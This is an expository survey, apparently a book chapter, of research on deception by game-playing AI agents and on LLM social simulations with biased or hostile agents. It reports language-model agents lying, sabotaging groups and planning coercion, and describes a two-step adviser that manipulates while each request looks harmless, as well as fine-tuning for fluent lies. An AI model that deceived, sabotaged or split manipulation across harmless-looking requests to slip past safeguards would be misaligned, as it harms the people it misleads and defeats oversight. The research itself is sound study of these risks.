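Wall Street traders used to play Liar's Poker with the serial numbers on dollar bills. Each player keeps their digits hidden from the others. A player who bids "four 2s" claims that the digit 2 occurs at least four times across all hands, and the next player must raise the bid or challenge it. Once everyone else has challenged, the bidder can keep the bid or make a higher one, called a rebid. The players then count the digits. The bidder collects one unit from each opponent if the bid holds and pays each of them one unit if it doesn't.

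Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained an agent called Solly on small versions of the game, such as one where each player has three digits from 1 to 3. Solly played billions of hands against itself. The training method steers play towards an equilibrium, in which no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy, as in the solution for Ann and Ben. The method guarantees this only for two players.

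Solly then faced seven veterans of 1980s and 1990s trading floors. It won 48% of 100 hands in the smallest two-player game, 55% of 100 in a larger one, and 54% of 100 against two humans at once. In that last game it gained 17 units per 100 hands, with a standard error of 15, so luck could explain the result. Solly was about as good as the experts, but these results don't show it was better. It also had weaknesses that an agent trained purely to exploit it could use to win 56% of hands against it in the smallest game.

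Solly bluffed more than its opponents. In the three-player game, it rebid in about 33% of hands, compared with about 8% for each human. Solly did at least as well as the humans, so experienced players' long-held view that so much rebidding is unwise was probably too cautious.

Language models had the opposite problem. GPT-4.1 lost 60% of 1,000 hands to Solly and never rebid, and OpenAI's o3 lost 55%. Both based their play on the odds and generally assumed that nobody was bluffing. Newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also lost to Solly unaided. When the researchers added Solly's recommended probabilities to the prompt at each decision, most models improved, and some beat Solly.

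Bluffing more often does not in itself improve play. In *Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026), seven inexpensive language models played a card game in which players can make face-down offers that include worthless money cards. Over 242 games, two simple hand-written programs ranked above most of the models. Undisciplined bluffing and overbidding were both associated with losing. Ann's example predicts the bluffing result, because she gains nothing by bluffing with every low card.

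### Choosing moves by what others will believe

In hidden-role games, players know their own side but not everyone else's, and a disloyal minority tries to avoid discovery. Starace and colleagues describe Bayesian Belief Manipulation, a method by Aitchison and colleagues for such games. A disloyal agent using this method predicts how each possible move would change the other players' beliefs about its role, then picks one that advances its aims while keeping their suspicion low.

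Take a game with five players, one of whom is a traitor. A loyal player starts by giving each of the other four a 25% chance of being the traitor. The agent, which is the traitor, comes across a body while this player is watching. It can report the body or walk on. Suppose loyal players report bodies 80% of the time and traitors 40%. By Bayes' rule, the observer's suspicion becomes

if it walks on: (0.25 × 0.6) / (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2) = 0.50

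if it reports: (0.25 × 0.4) / (0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.8) ≈ 0.14

Walking on doubles the suspicion, and reporting nearly halves it. The agent has to weigh 36 extra points of suspicion against any gain from walking on, such as getting closer to its next victim. If it reports to lower suspicion, it deceives by making a true statement.

The trick stops working if traitors overuse it. Once observers learn that traitors always report bodies, a report raises their suspicion to 29%, above its starting level. Like Ann, the agent has to vary what it does.

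### Language models with a secret role

Solly and the belief-manipulating agent deceive through moves. Language models can also talk, and researchers have used several games to see what they say.

In Among Us, a few impostors kill crewmates while the rest of the crew completes tasks. When someone finds a body, the survivors meet and vote on whom to eject. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 text-based games with four to eight players, all copies of Llama 3.2. Another model, Gemini, sorted the deceptive statements into types. Equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal talk, made up 91.2%. Outright falsehoods made up 2.2% and concealment 0.7%, and the rest were unclassifiable. None of the types predicted who won.

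Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training discourages lies but not vagueness. However, equivocation also dominated among the crewmates, who had no secret role to hide, so the classifier may have been detecting vagueness in general. Concealment is also hard to recognise from a single remark. Equivocation increased with the number of ejections (r = 0.56), which the researchers interpret as a response to social pressure, but games with more ejections also have more meetings and therefore more talk.

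Later results suggest the pattern is specific to that model or that way of counting. *Lies We Can See* (2026) studied a similar game with newer models that could also see their surroundings. Among the most successful impostors, equivocation and concealment together made up at most 1% of deceptive acts. Gemini 3 Flash won mainly by pretending to do tasks in front of witnesses, which it did 15 to 18 times per game. Kimi K2.5 relied on invention and answered accusations with false counter-accusations about seven times per game.

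Avalon allows deception to build up over time. A leader proposes a team for each mission, everyone votes on it, and disloyal team members can secretly make the mission fail. The loyal side needs three successful missions out of five. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) ran 188 games with GPT-5.1 agents, most of which remembered earlier games. In one series, the same five agents played 50 games. After each game, the agents learned everyone's role and wrote notes about one another for the next game.

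The agents soon developed reputations. After 20 games, Ellawela ranked the five agents by the number of favourable words about them in the notes. Over the next 30 games, the top two joined 46% more teams than the bottom two. All five were the same model under different names, so their reputations can hardly have reflected lasting differences in character. Luck in the roles they were assigned may explain much of the gap. Notes written once Bob's role was known called him "straightforward" 27 times after games in which he was loyal and never after games in which he was disloyal. The agents sometimes noted the danger, and one warned that relying on past games "can be a trap" if a trusted player had since turned evil.

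Ellawela also varied how long the model reasoned before acting. In five-player games, disloyal players let early missions succeed to gain trust in 9 of 12 games at medium or high reasoning effort, compared with 27 of 76 at low effort. The difference is large, but 12 games is a small sample, and the tactic was slightly less common at high effort than at medium.

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) had twenty GPT-5-mini agents play a game in which they built up industry and armies, attacked their neighbours, and drew on a shared environment whose collapse would end the game for everyone. The researchers falsely told the agents that they could restore this environment. Each turn, the agents announced whom they would attack next, if anyone, and the researchers compared these announcements with what the agents did.

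Of these announcements, 44% were false even when the instructions didn't mention lying, and 65% were false when the instructions permitted it. Most of the increase came from diversions, in which an agent named one target and attacked another. These rose from 17% to 34% of announcements. Most of the other false announcements were bluffs, or threats that the agent didn't carry out. Attacks after a promise of peace never exceeded about 2%, but this is a share of all announcements, so it doesn't measure how reliable promises of peace were.

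As with Cicero, a false announcement may reflect a change of mind rather than a lie. To tell the two apart, *When Agents Lie* has agents write a private plan, make an announcement, and then act. In the games with the most deception, more than 90% of the broken announcements already contradicted the private plan. Many of the false announcements in the sustainability game were therefore plausibly lies, but the rate varied between games, and Bhandary and colleagues recorded no private plans.

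### An adviser designed to mislead

In all these games, the rules gave someone a reason to deceive. Starace and Soule (2026), in *Intentional Deception as Controllable Capability in LLM Agents*, instead built a character whose only purpose was to mislead. In their text-based role-playing game, a small Llama model plays the target agent, which explores a dungeon with one of nine moral outlooks and one of four motives: wealth, safety, speed or wanderlust. Before acting, the agent can ask an adviser a question.

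The adviser works in two steps:

1. It reverses the target's profile, turning good into evil and a love of exploration into a love of speed, and asks a language model which action would suit this opposite character.
2. It gives a second model the target's real profile and asks it to make that action sound appealing.

Neither model receives an instruction to deceive. In one case, a knight was recruiting villagers to protect merchants from bandits, and an evil character who valued safety asked how far away the knight was. The adviser ignored the question and replied that joining the patrols would keep the character safe and bring in a steady income, and the character joined.

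Over 2,863 games, the share of targets that stayed true to their profile fell from 39.3% without an adviser to 32.0% with one. Most of the effect came from targets motivated by wanderlust, whose rate fell from 49.6% to 34.5%. The drops for the other three motives were too small to rule out chance. Yet the targets motivated by wanderlust followed the advice least often (58.0% of the time, compared with 61.2% overall), so a monitor that tracked only compliance would have missed the most affected group.

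The experiment had no honest adviser for comparison, so some of the harm could have come from irrelevant or confusing advice. One type of target did 24.7 points better with the deceptive adviser than without it. The researchers also supplied each target's profile, so the experiment did not test whether the adviser could work out what the target wants. Their separate inference program identified motives with at least 98% accuracy but moral outlooks only 49% of the time, so an adviser that had to rely on it would probably do worse.

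Starace and Soule classed 88.5% of the adviser's responses as misdirection through true statements and 10.5% as fabrication. Starace and colleagues give a somewhat higher misdirection figure, 95.8%, for the same design. The 88.5% includes responses the target ignored, so it doesn't show that misdirection works better than lying. It also doesn't show that models prefer misdirection, because the second step calls for appealing framing but not for invention.

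### What ordinary models would have shown anyway

Language models can deceive without being built to. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 agents gather resources, using prompts that didn't mention deception or strategy. When all the agents' goals were aligned, 28.65% of their messages were deceptive, compared with 21.65% when the agents competed. It is strange that the agents with the least to gain deceived the most, and the result may depend on what the researchers counted as deception. Even so, the 44% rate in the sustainability game is also evidence that models deceive without being told to, since nobody had told those agents they could lie.

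Secret roles are useful mainly because researchers know who the impostor is and can check each statement against the facts. Researchers can also change one condition at a time. Bhandary and colleagues did this and found that permission to lie produced more diversions but hardly any more broken promises of peace. The Among Us study made less use of these advantages. Its main result describes how one model talks, and the same pattern appeared in players without a secret role.

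*Even More Deception* (2026) gave some agents in the hidden-role game Werewolf a secret wish to cause harm, a motive beyond those the rules supply. Some of the werewolves with this wish cast suspicion on their own teammates, or on themselves, when that served the hidden goal. An observer who knew only their role would have mistaken this for bad play.

Researchers learned things from Solly and the misleading adviser that they could not have learned by watching ordinary models. The language models that played against Solly rarely considered bluffing, so their play could not have revealed that frequent rebidding is sound. Researchers learned from the adviser that two harmless-looking requests can add up to manipulation, which matters for any safeguard that inspects requests one by one.

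### From games to fraud

Starace and colleagues argue that deceptive techniques from games are "directly transferable" to fraud, but in their own case studies they conclude that neither Solly nor Bayesian Belief Manipulation could work outside its game.

This is clearly right for Solly, which needs a short list of legal bids, a fixed number of players, known odds, a count at the end that settles who was right, and billions of practice hands. Even the theory behind it fits fraud poorly. Ann limits her bluffs because Ben knows the game and will start calling if she bluffs too often. A swindler's victim usually doesn't know there is a game, and the next victim hasn't seen the last one lose. Without an opponent who adapts, the swindler has no reason to stop at one bluff in three bets.

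The case of Bayesian Belief Manipulation is less clear. Starace and colleagues say that real life lacks the conditions it needs, such as distinct, visible actions and observers who update probabilities. But a bank's automated fraud checks operate under much like those conditions, since they watch individual transactions and adjust a score for each customer. A criminal would still have to discover how the score responds, whereas a game designer can look it up.

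Bluffing learned in language transfers to other settings more easily than bluffing learned in game moves. Starace and colleagues describe an agent for Werewolf, by Xu and colleagues, that sorts possible statements into a limited set of strategies. An algorithm from poker research works out how often to use each strategy, and a language model is fine-tuned to speak accordingly. The model then makes fluent false claims about roles and invents evidence. The training procedure could be applied to other conversations, but only if someone can score which lies worked. A game provides that score after every round, while a fraudster would have to collect it from real victims, slowly and at some risk.

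Other tactics in these games work outside them. Choosing words for their effect on the listener, cooperating early to win trust, and presenting a bad option as what the victim already wants would all be useful in an investment scam. But confidence tricksters used these tactics long before computers, so their appearance in a game doesn't mean that fraudsters learned them there.

The closest thing to a test of transfer is Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2026), in *LieCraft*. They wrote one hidden-role game and retold it in ten settings, including a fantasy quest, a financial crisis, an insurance company and a hospital. The rules stayed the same, and players chose for themselves whether to cooperate or secretly sabotage the group. Twelve models played more than 1,000 games. These are the shares of missions in which four of them chose to cooperate:

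| Model | Fantasy | Finance | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 | 12% | 83% | 95% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 15% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 13% | 23% |

Qwen2.5 sabotaged the fantasy quest most of the time but seldom did so as a financier or an insurer. Gemma tended to cooperate in the fantasy and insurance settings but to commit sabotage in finance. A model's behavior in an obvious game is therefore a poor guide to its behavior in a business setting, where it may choose sabotage more or less often. Olson and colleagues also tested versions of the open models with their tendency to refuse requests removed. These versions chose sabotage more often but were worse at winning, so a model that is more willing to deceive is not necessarily better at it.

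All ten settings in LieCraft still had points, rounds and accusations, so it doesn't measure fraud itself. *DecepEval* (2026) comes closer, using 28 professional scenarios with no game involved. It compares a neutral version of each task with one that adds pressure, incentive, opportunity or conflict, conditions drawn from theories of why people commit fraud. The nine leading models tested had not been trained to deceive, but these additions increased deception, even in models that rarely deceived in the neutral version.

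Neither study shows whether practicing deception in a game makes a model better at fraud. To find out, researchers would have to train one copy of a model to deceive in Werewolf, leave another untrained, and give both the same professional tasks. None of the game studies described here made that comparison.

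## Simulated societies with biased and hostile agents

Researchers who want to know how prejudice or hostility affects a society often build a social simulation, a computer model in which many agents follow rules or play characters, and run it to see what the group does. Early models put the bias into a single line that anyone can read. Recent ones use a language model to generate each agent's behaviour, which makes the agents more lifelike but the bias much harder to locate.

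### Segregation from a mild preference

The economist Thomas Schelling published the best-known example in 1971. His model puts two kinds of agents on a grid and lets each one move if too few of its neighbours are of its own kind. A small version might have 16 cells, with seven agents of kind A, seven of kind B and two cells left empty. An agent's neighbours are the ones directly above, below, left and right of it. It is content if at least half of them are of its own kind, so an even mixture satisfies every agent. The model goes through the cells from left to right and top to bottom, and moves each discontented agent to the nearest empty cell where it would be content.

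```
Before         After
A B A B        A A B B
A . B A        A A B B
B A . B        A . B B
A B A B        A A . B
```

The B in the second cell of the top row, whose two neighbours are both As, moves first. In the empty cell just below, only one of its three neighbours would be a B, which is too few, so it takes the other empty cell, where two of its four neighbours are Bs. After seven more moves every agent is content, with the As on the left and the Bs on the right. The number of matching pairs of neighbours has risen from 2 of 16 to 15 of 17. Placing the same agents at random would produce about 46% matching pairs, so the unusually mixed start doesn't explain the result.

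If each agent wants only a quarter of its neighbours to be like it, the same procedure stops with 13 of 20 pairs matching, or 65%, even though every agent would accept being outnumbered three to one. Anyone can repeat the exercise with a handful of coins, though a different order of moves would change these figures, and a grid this small proves nothing by itself.

In Schelling's model, mild preferences are enough to segregate the grid, though an observer who saw only the result would probably infer strong prejudice. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) points out that Schelling explained a mechanism of segregation without copying any particular community. His model therefore can't establish whether a given city was divided by mild preferences or by landlords, banks and laws.

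### Closed minds and hostile accounts

Opinion models build in a different failing, closed-mindedness. In the bounded-confidence model, agents take account only of opinions fairly close to their own. In the version by Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause, agent i holds an opinion xᵢ, here a number from 0 to 100. In each round it adopts the average of all opinions xⱼ, its own included, for which

|xⱼ − xᵢ| < ε

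The threshold ε sets how much disagreement an agent will tolerate. Here are four agents under two thresholds:

| Round | ε = 25 | ε = 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10, 30, 60, 80 | 10, 30, 60, 80 |
| 1 | 20, 20, 70, 70 | 20, 33.3, 56.7, 70 |
| 2 | 20, 20, 70, 70 | 26.7, 36.7, 53.3, 63.3 |
| 3 | 20, 20, 70, 70 | 38.9, 45, 45, 51.1 |
| 4 | 20, 20, 70, 70 | 45, 45, 45, 45 |

No agent in either column dislikes any other, yet with the lower threshold two camps form at once and stay 50 points apart. With the higher threshold, the agents that start at 30 and 60 take account of each other and pull their own sides towards the middle until all four agree.

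The same rule can represent a malicious botnet, a network of fake accounts under one operator's control. Researchers simulate botnets to learn what damage they could do and which defences would limit it, without exposing real users to them. A bot is an agent that never changes its opinion. If one joins the two camps in the left-hand column with an opinion of 100, it has no effect, because the nearest agent is 30 points away. At 90, it draws the upper camp to 76.7 in the first round, then to 81.1, and eventually almost to 90, while the lower camp stays at 20. The bot widens the gap from 50 points to nearly 70 without winning over anyone from the other side, so a platform that looked only for people who had switched sides would miss the harm.

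How far this holds on a real platform depends on whether people ignore distant opinions, as the rule assumes. But the assumption is explicit, so a critic can replace it. *Too human to model* (Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell, 2026) illustrates this advantage with a model of how a new product spreads. In each step, usually a year, a person adopts the product with probability p because of advertising, or with probability q times the share of their neighbours who already have it. With p at 0.01 and q at 0.15, a person has a 1% chance of adopting the product that year if none of their neighbours have it, and about an 8% chance if half of them do. A researcher who doubts the resulting curve can change p or q, run the model again and see which one mattered. Colby tested PARRY in a similar way when he replaced its rules with random choice and found that they had contributed little.

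### Language models that take sides

Language-model agents can show bias without being instructed to. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a short description of its character, such as a 35-year-old software engineer who values evidence, and had it answer a multiple-choice question alone. They then showed it the answers of two other agents, one with a similar character and one with a different character, and had it answer again, without instructing it to favour the similar agent.

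In the main test, the two other agents gave different wrong answers. The researchers measured how often agents that had first answered correctly switched to each wrong answer. The "Tribe Coefficient" is the rate of switching to the similar agent's answer minus the rate of switching to the different agent's answer, so it is zero if there is no favouritism. On a set of difficult exam questions, GPT-4o's coefficient was 4.3 percentage points when the two others differed only slightly in how similar they were to it, and 20.8 points when one was almost identical to it and the other had nothing in common with it. For the small model Qwen3-8B, the coefficient rose from 0 to 35.5 points.

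Favouritism also affected how agents used good advice. When the difference in character was greatest, GPT-4o answered 52.8% of questions correctly if both other agents were wrong. A correct answer from the different agent raised this to 58.0%, and one from the similar agent raised it to 87.0%. The favouritism almost disappeared when the researchers hid the characters, and it fell substantially when they told the agent to judge each answer only on its merits.

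The word "tribe" may not fit these results. When GPT-4o saw only one wrong answer, it adopted that answer 38.3% of the time if it came from a similar agent and 30.8% if it came from a dissimilar one, so most of the effect was deference to any agent. Similarity may also have served as a sign of competence. In Lei and colleagues' printed example, the software engineer hears from a data scientist and an artist. Trusting the data scientist on a technical question is sensible, even if the data scientist turns out to be wrong. Favouritism tended to be stronger in subjects where GPT-4o did worse alone (r = −0.70 across 57 subjects). Lei and colleagues interpret this as falling back on group identity under strain, but an agent looking for an expert would behave the same way. They acknowledge that they did not test whether the bias resembles the human one.

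Using meaningless groups avoids the problem of competence, because there is no reason to think that one group is more competent than the other. In 1970 the psychologist Henri Tajfel reported that people favour their own group even when an experimenter assigns the groups arbitrarily. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 64 language-model agents, described as students at one school and split at random into two groups. Each agent divided points between two others by choosing one of 13 columns in a table. In one version, column 7 gives both recipients 12 points, while column 1 gives 18 to the first and 6 to the second.

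When both recipients belonged to the same group, the agents chose column 6.9 on average, which is close to equal shares. When only one recipient came from the agent's own group, the average fell to 4.2, which gave about 15 points to the insider and 9 to the outsider. The agents still favoured insiders, though less strongly (4.7), when each point the insider gained took about two from the outsider. They favoured insiders much more strongly (2.8) when each point gained took only half a point from the outsider.

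The agents stopped doing this once the researchers told them that the other group consisted of humans, and the averages returned to between 6.7 and 7.0 in all three versions. The study's title therefore describes a special case. The "humans" were also simulated, and the bias against them came back only in later tests that undermined the agents' belief that they were dealing with people. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models absorbed group bias from human writing and that a separate norm about treating humans fairly restrains it.

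Tajfel's experiment appears in many psychology textbooks, so a model might recognise it and reproduce the result without having any general tendency to favour its group. Wu and colleagues warn of the same problem in simulations that replay known events, where a model may identify the event even if the prompt omits names and dates. An allocation task that looked nothing like Tajfel's would be a better test of that tendency.

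*Dark Triad and Seven Deadly Sins* reports that models in simulated offices formed coalitions, took credit for work and issued ultimatums without being told to coerce anyone. In another of its experiments, the same model refused to coerce anyone when the prompt stressed ethics, but worked out full schemes of coercion when the prompt stressed deference. The study also looked at agents that hoarded resources or left the work to others, which are familiar office failings outside the Dark Triad (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy).

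The study attributes the coercion to the descriptions of working life that models learn from, in which coercion is statistically normal. That may be true, but if rewording the prompt takes a model from refusal to full cooperation, as in the experiment with two prompts, the amount of coercion in the simulation depends heavily on the researcher's wording. This limits what a simulated office can reveal about real ones. The study is a useful warning for companies that deploy teams of agents, where one agent's cheating may also spread to others, but drawing conclusions about human workplaces would require comparing the simulation with them.

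### Clumsy villains and agreeable strangers

These agents took sides and bullied with little encouragement, but a test by Yi and colleagues suggests that language models don't play hostile people well on request. When models played 800 characters, their scores fell as the characters became less moral.

The characters came from literary scenes. Each model received a profile, a scene and an instruction to perform as an expert actor. Other language models then listed every lapse from the character and rated its severity from 1 to 5. The score was

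S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

where D is the sum of the ratings, Dₘ is the worst single one, and T is the number of times the character spoke. In one scene Maeve, a queen who manipulates people through charm, tries to seduce the suspicious king Erawan to get into his tower. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match. Its Maeve gave away a valuable secret for nothing, a lapse of 5 points, and snarled with rage, which cost another 3. That left her with 0.5, plus 0.15 for each time she spoke. Erawan, who should have been calculating, threatened to send her home in pieces.

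Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which they think discourages deceit more than it discourages anger. They point out that lapses involving negative traits were the most severe on average (3.41, compared with 3.16 for positive traits), and that Claude models ranked near the top for general conversation but in the lower half for villains. However, of the 18 models, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 played villains worst, and the study doesn't single out either for strict safety training. The researchers also didn't compare any model before and after safety training. Scheming may be harder to write than anger, because a schemer has to pursue a hidden plan over several exchanges. The graders were also language models, and they may not recognise cunning if they can't write it.

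Whatever the cause, the error would distort a simulation. A society of these villains would have plenty of bullies but hardly any con artists, so its victims would see the danger coming.

Models are also too pleasant when they aren't asked to play a villain. In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) had eight models from three families hold group conversations in simulated chatrooms, then compared these conversations with two collections of human chats. The models' messages were more positive than the humans' and contained fewer words of disagreement and negation. Successive messages also resembled each other more, and the first topic raised usually dominated the rest of the conversation. In rooms of more than five participants, conversations became steadily more cheerful as the group grew, up to the maximum of 32.

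The models also invented an unrepresentative workforce. When the researchers let them choose their characters' roles, between 27% and 62% were professionals such as engineers and teachers, compared with about 10% of the world's workers. Farm workers, fishers and labourers make up 40% of the real workforce but never exceeded 6.4% of the invented one. Books have a similar slant, with professionals accounting for 52% of the occupations they mention. To investigate the models' cheerfulness, Bian and colleagues examined two collections of rated answers, of the kind that companies use to train models, and found that the higher-rated answers were more positive on average. They acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove that the ratings made the models cheerful.

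They warn that a simulation of panic buying or online misinformation could show everyone calmly discussing the matter, leading officials to underestimate the danger. A test of defences against botnets would have the same fault. But the agents in the chatrooms had nothing at stake, no scarce resources and no reason to quarrel. In Bhandary and colleagues' game, agents competing for territory often made false announcements, although nobody had suggested lying. The agents' agreeableness seems limited to idle conversation and can disappear once they have something to win.

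Reasoning before answering doesn't reliably fix this. In the chatrooms, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's reasoning model were less cheerful than the others, and on one of the two comparisons o3 was no more positive than people. But in the villain test, models with optional reasoning scored 2.57 for villains with it on and 2.59 with it off.

### Partisans who never cross the line

If the default agent is too agreeable, an obvious remedy is to give it strong opinions taken from real people. Michailidis and Santos (2026) examined this approach in *The Challenge of Realistic Personas in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, using a simulated network resembling Twitter with 500 agents, all run by the small model GPT-4o-mini. The personas came from a large survey of American voters. A typical persona included the agent's age, job, religion, hobbies, party and 2020 vote, along with the people and institutions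 it loved and hated.

At each step an agent read ten posts, five from accounts it followed and five that an algorithm chose to favour the other party. It could repost one, share a news story or do nothing. After a repost, it decided whether to follow the author. The researchers ran each version ten times for 5,000 steps and measured political separation with the index

EI = (EL − IL) / (EL + IL)

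where EL is the number of links between the parties and IL the number within them. Complete separation gives −1. On the real Twitter, 20% to 33% of such links crossed party lines, which corresponds to an index between −0.6 and −0.34. The agents with full personas formed almost no links across party lines, even though half of what they read came from an algorithm meant to expose them to the other side.

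The researchers then removed political details in stages. Removing them from the agents' public profiles made no significant difference. Links between the parties increased significantly when the lists of loves and hates and the statement of party were removed from the private instructions, and dropping the 2020 vote strengthened the trend. The agents still had their liberal or conservative leanings and their views on the country's problems. Michailidis and Santos conclude that the model treats a description of a person as a set of orders. A woman who tells a survey that she hates Donald Trump may still follow a cousin who votes for him, but an agent with that sentence in its prompt behaves as if it had been told to act on that hatred.

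This is a preliminary result from one small model, and part of it is unsurprising, because agents that know less about their politics have less to sort themselves by. The comparison with real users is more important, but the Twitter figures come from a study published in 2016, while the personas describe voters in the 2020 election, and people may have sorted themselves more strictly by then. Even so, a fall from at least 20% to almost nothing would be a very large change.

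### Why the spread matters as much as the average

The agents in the chatrooms are too agreeable and the simulated partisans are too extreme, but in both cases the agents differ too little from one another. Wu and colleagues call this the "average persona". Training rewards a model for predicting the most likely text, so it tends to produce the typical response of whatever group it is imitating and to leave out the unusual ones. A model asked to play a person gives the standard polite person, and one asked to play several hundred strong Democrats gives the standard strong Democrat each time.

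One example comes from a game in which players pick a number between 0 and 100 and try to hit two-thirds of the average choice. GPT-4's most common choices were the same as people's: 33, 50 and 66. But people also picked many other numbers, which GPT-4 rarely did, so a researcher who compared only the most common choices would have overrated the imitation.

When simulated agents vary less than real people, a simulation of hostile behaviour can predict the opposite of what would happen. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed this in 1978 with an imagined crowd of 100 people, each of whom joins a riot once enough others have. One person will riot alone, the next needs one other rioter, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins, and soon all 100 are rioting. If everyone instead had the crowd's average threshold of 49.5, nobody would start, so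 a simulation whose agents were right only on average would predict no riot.

Making every agent more hostile wouldn't fix this. If all 100 thresholds dropped to 10, the street would stay quiet, and if they all dropped to 0, everyone would riot at once. Neither outcome resembles a riot that builds up from one person or would help the police decide when to step in.

### What such simulations can show

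Wu and colleagues would keep simulations with language models but want researchers to limit their claims to what they have checked. Of the 21 published studies they reviewed, 14 compared the agents with real people in some way. All 14 checked the average, but only nine checked the spread, and most of those found that the agents varied less than people do. Nine of the 21 studies asked questions whose answers depend on differences between people, such as how opinions polarise, but only four of these checked both the average and the spread.

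Their rule is that the more a question depends on human variety, the more evidence of variety a study should supply. If the agents vary too little but are right on average, researchers can still report broad patterns in the group, but shouldn't rely on exact proportions or on what happens to any single agent. If the average is wrong as well, researchers may learn nothing about people from the simulation. Most of the field meets this standard reasonably well, as 18 of the 21 studies claimed only broad patterns. But one of those 18 described its simulated stock market as realistic without comparing it with a real one.

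Zeng and colleagues raise a deeper objection, which would apply even if the agents were perfect. A model is useful when it leaves out detail, and a language model puts the detail back in. The researchers imagine rebuilding their product model with talking agents, including Novy, who loves gadgets, and Stony, who distrusts them. If each step is a year, one conversation has to stand for a year of talk. Novy and Stony may chat about the weather, so the researcher tells them to stick to the product. They may never reach a decision, so the researcher sets a limit. They forget last year's conversation, so the researcher adds a memory. Stony has to stay cautious yet change his mind believably over the decades. By the end, the agents are too constrained to behave naturally but still too complicated to explain anything, and nobody can tell which of the researcher's choices produced the sales curve.

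This thought experiment overstates how helpless the researcher is. Michailidis and Santos found the source of their agents' extremism by deleting a few sentences at a time. Wang and colleagues changed the description of the other group and found that the bias disappeared. Researchers can therefore experiment by changing sentences in a prompt, but this works less well than changing p and q because a single sentence may change several things at once. The word "human" might bring to mind fairness, politeness or the suspicion of being tested, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

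Zeng and colleagues accept that language-model agents suit other purposes, including mock trials, negotiation exercises and training for clinicians. These uses depend on the conversation itself and don't require explaining a whole society. Colby's plan to let students practise on PARRY is similar, and such practice is probably the least disputed reason to build a difficult character.

Defenders of the simulations reply that simulations allow experiments that would be too slow, expensive or risky with people. Wu and colleagues summarise several of their arguments. Anthis and colleagues call the method promising if researchers address its bias and lack of diversity. Others hope to test interventions in simulations before anyone applies them to real communities. Ashery and colleagues found that groups of agents developed shared conventions and collective biases that no one had programmed, which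 is evidence that the agents do more than repeat their training text. Wu and colleagues answer that such conventions may still reflect regularities in that text.

The best evidence for the defence comes from surveys. Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of thousands of real respondents and found that its answers reproduced many of the links between people's backgrounds, attitudes and votes. Bisbee and colleagues later found that ChatGPT's answers came close to the average opinions in an American election survey but varied much less than those of real respondents. Some statistical analyses of its answers led to conclusions opposite to those from the real data, and the same prompt gave different results at different times.

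Behaviour also varies between models. In repeated games where each player can cooperate or betray the other, Fontana and colleagues found Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 more forgiving than people, while Akata and colleagues found models that never cooperated again after a betrayal. Llama 3 was more exploitative than Llama 2. Replacing one model version with the next may therefore change how vindictive a simulated society is, even if the personas stay the same.

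The defenders are right that some of these experiments have no acceptable human equivalent. No one should release a botnet on a real community to see what happens. But needing a substitute is no reason to think that it behaves like the community, and the evidence so far shows errors in both directions. The agents of Bian and colleagues were too calm, which would make a botnet look less dangerous than it is. Those in a social-network simulation that Wu and colleagues reviewed were more inclined than people to follow the crowd, which would make it look more dangerous.

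### How much vice a simulation needs

Some simulations need agents with vices. Wu and colleagues note that training a model to be unbiased or more rational can make it unsuitable for research into how bias shapes society. Exaggerated vices don't help either, so a study of fraud would not be useful if every simulated swindler were overtly aggressive.

A more vicious agent is not necessarily a more accurate one, so researchers have to estimate the strength of a vice as they would any other number in a model. The snarling Maeve scored lower because she was more openly hostile than the character she was meant to be. The partisans became more realistic in one respect when the researchers took hatred out of their instructions. On Schelling's grid, residents who want half their neighbors to be like them produce a different city from residents who want a quarter, and only evidence about real residents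 could show which figure to use.

More elaborate ways of giving a model a character still require that evidence. Krabbe and Shi (2026), in *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?*, fine-tuned two small models on forum posts and dialogues labelled by personality type. The tuned models played the types no better than the original models did with only a prompt. Even this result is uncertain, because the three language models that judged the 225 dialogues from each version agreed poorly with one another. The personality types were ordinary, so fine-tuning for antisocial traits might produce different results, but testing that would still require a better judge.

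The risk also depends on the method. Schelling's rule and the stubborn bot in the opinion model can do nothing outside their programs, and they are enough to show how separation or polarisation can arise. Agents need to write manipulative messages only if the simulation depends on what they say, as in a test of whether moderators can spot manipulation. Those messages would also work on real people. Before building such agents, researchers should have a human measurement to aim for, as Michailidis and Santos had with their 20% to 33%. Wu and colleagues found that studies of social networks often lack one. Without it, researchers can't tell whether making the agents more hostile has improved the simulation.

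## Personality experiments: training and steering models toward antisocial traits

Psychologists have measured antisocial character in people for decades, so researchers who give a model such a character have human results to compare it with, which many simulated societies lack. Most of them work with the Dark Triad, three traits that the psychologists Delroy Paulhus and Kevin Williams grouped together in 2002:

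- Machiavellianism is a cynical readiness to manipulate people for long-term gain.
- Narcissism is a grand view of oneself, with a sense of entitlement and a need for admiration.
- Psychopathy, in this sense, is impulsiveness and thrill-seeking with little concern for others.

The traits tend to occur together, and psychologists mostly study them in ordinary people, at levels well short of a clinical diagnosis. They usually measure the traits with a questionnaire, such as the Short Dark Triad (SD3), which has 27 statements, nine for each trait. People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The score for each trait is the average of its nine ratings, after the scorer reverses the ratings for the few statements worded in the opposite direction.

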